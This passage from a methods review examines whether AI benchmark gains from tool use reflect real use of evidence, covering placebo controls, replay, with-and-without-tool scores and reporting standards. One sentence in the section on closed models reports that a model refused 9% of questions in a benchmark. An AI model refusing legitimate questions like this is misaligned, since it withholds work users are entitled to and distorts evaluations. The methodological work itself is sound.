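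Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, develops a general rule for such controls, in which the experimenter repeats the whole procedure without the specific information under test and counts only the effect that exceeds this control. The study tests whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what actually caused that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned the expert in their explanations.

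In one test, Eftekharizadeh copied internal activity from when the model was answering into the point where it was explaining, which changed a measure of the explanation by 0.194. Copying activity from a version in which the expert had named a different wrong option changed it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect was therefore a general reaction to having activity copied in, much as most of DeepEyes's apparent gain also occurred with irrelevant crops.

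An early version of this test found a false effect because it deleted the expert's sentence in the comparison condition, which moved all the later words to new positions. When Eftekharizadeh used neutral text of equal length instead, the effect specific to the expert's choice became indistinguishable from zero. Keeping the length fixed can therefore matter even when length seems irrelevant to the question.

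### A control with scrambled labels

The main test looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that identified which option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted pattern recovered this information accurately (*R*² = 0.955). Erasing the pattern caused a small but clearly nonzero shift in the model's next-word probabilities at the start of its explanation, about 0.28% of the shift that changing the expert's choice would have caused.

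Eftekharizadeh compared it with two controls:

- **A random pattern** with the statistical shape of typical activity in the model. The real pattern had a larger effect in all three repeats.
- **A scrambled pattern**, fitted by the same procedure after shuffling the labels that recorded which option the expert had named. It reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

The result failed because a rule fixed in advance required the control's share to be reliably below 50%, and it was not. If the random pattern had been the only control, the result would have looked like a success. The scrambled pattern is the harder test because it includes whatever the fitting procedure produces by itself. It is an imperfect control because shuffling also changed which pairs of options occurred together, and Eftekharizadeh treats it as a stress test. The failure means only that this experiment did not establish the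 causal link, which may still exist.

The experimenter also has to check how large each edit was. Llama-3.2-1B, a fourth model, passed the test when Eftekharizadeh replaced the pattern with the one for a different expert choice instead of erasing it. But this edit was about three times as large as the edit in the scrambled control and about twelve times as large as the one in the random control. The larger edit could explain the larger effect, so Eftekharizadeh reports this flaw along with the pass.

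For cropped images, a comparable control would be a crop the model requested for a different question about the same picture. Requested crops usually frame an object, while random crops often show a patch of wall or sky. If the crop from the other question helps as much as the real one, the model may be reacting to any well-framed object rather than to the relevant one.

### Can a cheaper score replace the experiment?

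These controls require many extra runs, so developers often estimate a step's value with methods that take less compute. They may ask another model to judge the step, compare the log-probabilities the agent gives its actions, or use the agent's confidence. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) checked such scores in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, by comparing them with the results of replay. Replay returns to a particular turn, has the agent take either its original action or an alternative, and lets it continue many times. The difference in success rates measures how much the action mattered.

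The log-probability score mostly reflected how predictable the action was. It had a rank correlation of 0.752 with the probability the model assigned to its own action. After Zhang adjusted for that probability, the score's correlation with the replayed effect was −0.004.

In one run, the agent repeatedly tried to take a cloth from a toilet, although the simulation had returned a message that nothing happened. The model's confidence in these repetitions exceeded 0.9999, because a model stuck in a loop is very predictable. Replay showed that the choice of action at these turns considerably affected success.

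A rule that flagged low-confidence turns did no better than chance. It flagged 13.1% of all turns and 11.9% of the 540 turns that mattered.

The revised version from October 2026 is more cautious about the other scores. Judge scores agreed modestly with replay, so "no better than chance" is too strong for them. Zhang also took 30 failed runs, used confidence or the log-probability score to choose a turn, and tried a promising alternative action there. Success was 8.54 points higher than when the agent repeated its original action at the same turn. It was only 3.33 points higher than when the turn was chosen at random, a difference too uncertain to establish that the scores helped. Most of the improvement seems to have come from trying a better action, regardless of the turn.

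Replay is an imperfect reference too. Zhang ran two independent sets of replays for 172 turns, with 27,520 continuations in total, and their rankings of the effects correlated at only 0.330. If the noise in the two sets is independent, even a perfect score could correlate with either set at only about 0.57 (the square root of 0.330). Noise in the replays may therefore explain some of the poor results for scores that take less compute. The ordinary correlation between the two sets was much higher, at 0.736, probably because a few turns have large effects that show up in both sets, while most have effects too small to rank reliably. These results also come from a single simulated environment.

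*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) combines the two approaches. A predictor gives every decision a provisional score, and the researchers replay a selected few to correct the scores. Each correction is weighted by the inverse of the decision's chance of selection, so a decision with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. The average can then be right even if the predictor is poor, but the estimate for any single decision may be very noisy. The method works only if the software can restore the agent's tools and surroundings exactly and the researchers finalize the predictor before collecting the replays that will test it.

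### Signs and controls

The table lists what to look for in the data and which control can expose each error.

| Error | Sign in the data | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence looks unused:** several pieces each suffice | Removing any one changes nothing, but removing all lowers accuracy | Remove groups of evidence and report each subset |
| **Evidence looks unused:** a backup takes over | New searches follow the removal, or an early effect fades before the final answer | Block steps that were absent from the original run, and read the answer straight after the edit |
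| **Evidence looks unused:** it confirms a correct answer | Removal changes little, but the answer follows altered evidence | Substitute plausible evidence for another answer |
| **Evidence looks unused:** opposite effects cancel | The average is near zero, but some groups of questions show large effects | Report groups separately, and compare the size of changes with those after harmless edits |
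| **Evidence looks used:** the model reacts to a strange input | Accuracy with the placebo falls below accuracy with no evidence | Use several placebos and a condition with no evidence |
| **Evidence looks used:** the edit changes length or format | The answer also changes when the form changes but the facts stay | Keep the facts and change only the form |
| **Evidence looks used:** the procedure creates the effect | A scrambled version reproduces most of the effect | Repeat the whole procedure with scrambled labels or with evidence for another question |
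| **Evidence looks used:** the real edit is larger than the control edit | The two edits differ in measured size | Measure both edits and match them |
| **Either verdict:** a cheap score tracks confidence | Predictable or repeated actions score highly | Replay a random sample of steps |

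## What may be concluded from a benchmark gain?

A benchmark gain can support claims of different strength. A developer may say that a system scores higher, that access to a tool raises accuracy, that the content the tool returns raises accuracy, or that the model looks for evidence when it needs it and uses what it finds. For each claim, the table gives the least demanding test that would establish it and a published result that falls short of that test.

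| Claim | Weakest sufficient test | A result that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The system scores higher | Both systems answer the same questions under the same scoring, in enough runs to rule out chance | EvidenceLoop's 25.0% against 20.0% on 200 questions |
| Access to the tool raises accuracy | The same model answers with the tool on and with it off | TACO's 68.1% against 56.5% for the model it started from |
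| The returned content raises accuracy | The same model also answers with placebo evidence | Qwen3-VL's 5-point gain after training by Ma and colleagues |
| The model seeks and uses evidence when it needs it | The experimenter compares calls, and the effect of their content, on questions the model can and can't answer without the tool | Gemini 3.1 Pro's 40-point gain on VisualNeedle |

EvidenceLoop's lead could be due to chance, and TACO's could come from training. Ma and colleagues switched the tool on and off but never replaced a crop.

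A placebo test also needs a no-tool condition, because the content a tool returns can raise accuracy even when access to the tool lowers it, as Qwen3-4B's results on HotpotQA suggest.

The claim that a model seeks evidence when it needs it is the hardest to establish, because it concerns the model's choices as well as its answers. Suppose a model reliably answers 150 of 200 questions without its tool and fails the other 50. If it calls the tool on 40 of those 50 and on only 15 of the 150, it is calling the tool mostly when it needs it. A model that calls the tool on all 200 can gain just as much accuracy without distinguishing the questions it can answer alone from those it can't. The experimenter has to identify the questions the model fails in separate runs without the tool, then check that real tool output improves accuracy on those questions more than a placebo does.

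The content of the crops mattered for Gemini 3.1 Pro on VisualNeedle, but nearly every question there depends on a tiny detail, so a model that always zooms would do as well as one that zooms only when necessary. Qwen3-VL-8B used its crops well on V\* but made most of its tool calls when it already strongly favoured the right answer.

### A frontier model's score with tools

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They created it because leading models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on it with tools (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

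That figure measures the performance of the whole system. Measuring the tools' contribution requires the same model's score on the same questions without them. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% without tools, but the 17.4-point difference between the two scores also includes the effects of everything else that changed between the models.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's own report on Mythos Preview, gives the model's score as 64.7% with tools, 7.9 points higher than without. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE*, a leaderboard from February 2026, lists scores with and without tools for several Chinese models. The last column below shows each gain divided by the model's error rate without tools.

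| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Net share of errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 | 20.3 | 30% |
| GLM-5 | 30.5 | 50.4 | 19.9 | 29% |
| GLM-4.7 | 24.8 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1 | 40.8 | 15.7 | 21% |

Mythos Preview has the smallest gain partly because it had the fewest errors to fix. Developers may also have used different tools, budgets and sets of questions, so small gaps between rows are weak evidence of a real difference. Wizwand lists Claude Opus 4.5's 28.4% without tools in the general score column and its 43.4% with tools in a column for the full set, so the 15-point difference may include the effect of a change of questions.

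A well-matched pair shows that access to the tools raised accuracy, but not which part of the setup was responsible. With tools, Mythos Preview could search the web, fetch pages and run code. It also condensed its working text every 50,000 tokens, up to 3 million in total. Some of the 7.9-point gain may come from being able to work for longer. To find out, Anthropic could give the model the same token budget without tools and, in another condition, return search results for unrelated questions.

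Search may not have simply supplied missing facts. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, describes the questions as "Google-proof", meaning that they should require understanding rather than retrieval. Search may still turn up useful parts of an answer, and code may do a long calculation. A page may also give the answer away. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam, had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs of a leak, and counted confirmed cases as wrong answers. Any missed leak makes the gain too large, but counting confirmed leaks as wrong may make it too small, because the model might have answered some of those questions without the leaked page.

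A gain from a page that contains a leaked answer would also pass a placebo test, because the page's content caused the model's answer and an irrelevant page would not have. A gain can therefore come entirely from the evidence and still be a poor measure of the model's ability.

Large gains also require checking how each score was measured. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.8% on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on real documents. It scored 72.7% with an internal harness (the software that manages a model's run) and 87.6% with Python tools. If all three figures use the same measure, the harness produced most of the rise before Python tools were added. But only the first figure is labeled "strict pass rate", so even the size of the rise is uncertain.

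### What outsiders can test on a closed model

Outsiders can do many tests on a closed model if they run the tool themselves. The model sends its request to the tester's software, which can return a real result, an irrelevant one or nothing. For example, a tester can give black crops to GPT-5.4 or irrelevant paragraphs to Claude Haiku 4.5. These tests require only final answers, as do counts of flips and the dependence score that Yuan and colleagues use. If the provider runs the search on its own servers, a tester may be able to switch the tool off but usually can't change what it returns.

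Evidence gain, saturation and the True Thinking Score require token probabilities. Without them, a tester can force an answer many times after the real result and many times after the placebo, then compare how often the model is right, but this takes a lot of compute. With 100 answers in each condition and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so only a large effect of a single call would be detectable. An average over a whole benchmark needs far fewer answers per question.

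Replaying an edited run may be harder. Aleinikov (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2*, an engineer's guide to the model, that the model's preserved reasoning is bound to the conversation before it. If a tester edits an early tool result and replays the rest, as Guo and colleagues did with open models, the old reasoning may no longer be usable. The tester can avoid this by swapping a result as it arrives, since nothing earlier changes. Only developers can edit a closed model's internal activity or compare its training checkpoints.

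Safeguards can also distort the comparison. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. In some tests, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. If search results trigger more refusals than the bare questions do, a comparison of tool use and direct inference becomes partly a comparison of the two models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's data-retention rule would have exposed the puzzles. Anyone who writes new questions to test a closed model must also choose between exposing the questions and not running the test.

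### Higher accuracy with weaker reasoning

Even when a model uses its tool's output, higher accuracy may not come with better reasoning. Megagon Labs' *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs* summarises a paper accepted at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026. The researchers built a set of 1,679 competition-level mathematics problems to test models with tools such as code interpreters. Tools raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but in side-by-side comparisons of the written reasoning, models without tools won up to 41.5% more often.

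According to Megagon Labs, the models used tool output in place of reasoning. For example, a model asked for the largest whole number with some property might run code that checks every number up to a million, then report the largest one it found. The tool output caused the answer, which may be correct, but the model gives no reason why a larger number can't exist.

This is the reverse of the glove question, where the code returned nothing new. A placebo test would probably show a large evidence-mediated effect here, because wrong output would lead to wrong answers. The two headline figures are maxima and may come from different models, so they don't establish how much reasoning quality any one model lost while gaining accuracy. That loss matters little to someone who needs only the number, but someone who needs a proof, or who checks answers by reading the working, may be worse off despite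 the higher score. The loss may be avoidable, since the researchers report that a method for making models treat tool output as evidence improved both accuracy and reasoning.

### Does the origin of a gain matter?

A user who wants correct answers can reasonably value any gain that lasts, and hollow gains sometimes do. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, Thyme was the clearest case of a hollow gain, yet it improved more consistently than Qwen3-VL-8B, which depended much more on its crops. Thyme improved on all five benchmarks, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost accuracy on one.

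But Thyme's gain, which had carried over to new pictures, largely vanished in the tests by Guo and colleagues, probably because they used a better tool-free prompt. A user who already had that prompt would have gained little from the tool.

Whether a shortcut works on new data depends on what it relies on. If a model gains accuracy from patterns in one benchmark, as LLaVA-Video-7B did on VSI-Bench, most of the gain should disappear once those patterns change. Search agents score lower on *LiveBrowseComp*'s questions about recent facts, which suggests that memory also helps less on new data.

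Other gains that don't depend on evidence during the run carry over well to other questions, as ZwZ-8B's did from its newly generated training questions to established benchmarks. None of these studies directly compares how hollow and evidence-mediated gains hold up on new data. An experimenter could make this comparison by finding two tools with equal gains, one hollow and one evidence-mediated, and retesting both on newly written questions with several versions of the tool-free prompt.

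The source of a gain matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for longer runs. If a dummy call produces most of the gain, changing the prompt may produce it for less money. Guo and colleagues found that DeepEyesV2 wrote an average of 445 tokens per question with tools and 413 without, while the Pure-Text Reasoner wrote 275. With tools, DeepEyesV2 therefore wrote 8% more than it did without them and 62% more than the text-only model, yet the answers that tool use repaired and the answers it broke nearly cancelled out. Thyme wrote 272 tokens with tools and 259 without. These counts exclude the compute needed to run the code and read the returned images.

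More effort doesn't always buy a higher score either. Aleinikov reports two settings for Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark:

| Effort setting | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh | 49.1% | $14.19 | $28.90 |
| max | 45.7% | $44.70 | $97.81 |

The 3.4-point drop could be chance, but the extra $30.51 per task brought no visible improvement. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model led the general index at its maximum setting. It cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task, and it wrote 275 million tokens over the whole index, against a median of 72.8 million. A buyer would need its score at lower settings to judge what the extra text was worth.

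### What the benchmark is meant to measure

A claim about ability also depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) and found recurring problems with the abilities measured, the tasks and the scoring that undermined claims based on the results.

Adding a tool can change what a benchmark measures. Humanity's Last Exam tests what a model knows and can work out without tools, but with web search it also tests how well the system finds information. A higher score with search therefore isn't evidence that the model understands more.

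A high benchmark rank can also be a poor guide to performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of benchmark results. Work tasks differ from benchmarks in many ways, so the models' benchmark gains may still reflect real improvement.

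Li, Song and colleagues (2026) designed the benchmark *TIDE-Bench* to show what tools contribute. They ran Qwen3-4B without tools on several existing datasets and kept the 500 hardest questions from each. For HotpotQA, this cut 7,405 questions to 500 and lowered the model's score for matching the answer's words from 0.44 to 0. It also reduced the time needed to test the model on all six datasets in their comparison from 5.4 hours to about 55 minutes.

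The filter makes tools look better for Qwen3-4B itself, because it keeps only the HotpotQA questions that model missed without tools, which sets its tool-free score to zero. The filter can also raise the share of questions with faulty answer keys. If a model misses half of all questions, including every faulty one, the faulty share is twice as high among the missed questions as in the full set.

One of the new tasks avoids prior knowledge more directly. The model serves customers of a simulated online shop in 100 scripted conversations. It has to look up stock, orders and prices because the shop exists only in the test, so the model can't have memorized them.

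*TIDE-Bench* also scores "tool supportedness", which for factual questions means that the answer appears in or closely overlaps with the tool's results. This can catch unsupported answers, but like a check for correct citations, it doesn't show that the model got its answer from those results. Comparing each answer with tool results for other questions would show how often answers match by chance, especially short numerical ones.

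### What to report

A developer who credits a gain to evidence should publish these results:

- a matched baseline, with the same model, questions and scoring but no tool, under at least two wordings of the tool-free prompt
- a placebo arm, with the number of tool calls and unanswered runs beside its accuracy
- flips in both directions, such as 20 repaired and 8 broken rather than a net gain of 12
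- repeated runs of every condition, with the spread between them
- the cost of each condition in tokens, money and time, including tool execution and the reading of returned material.
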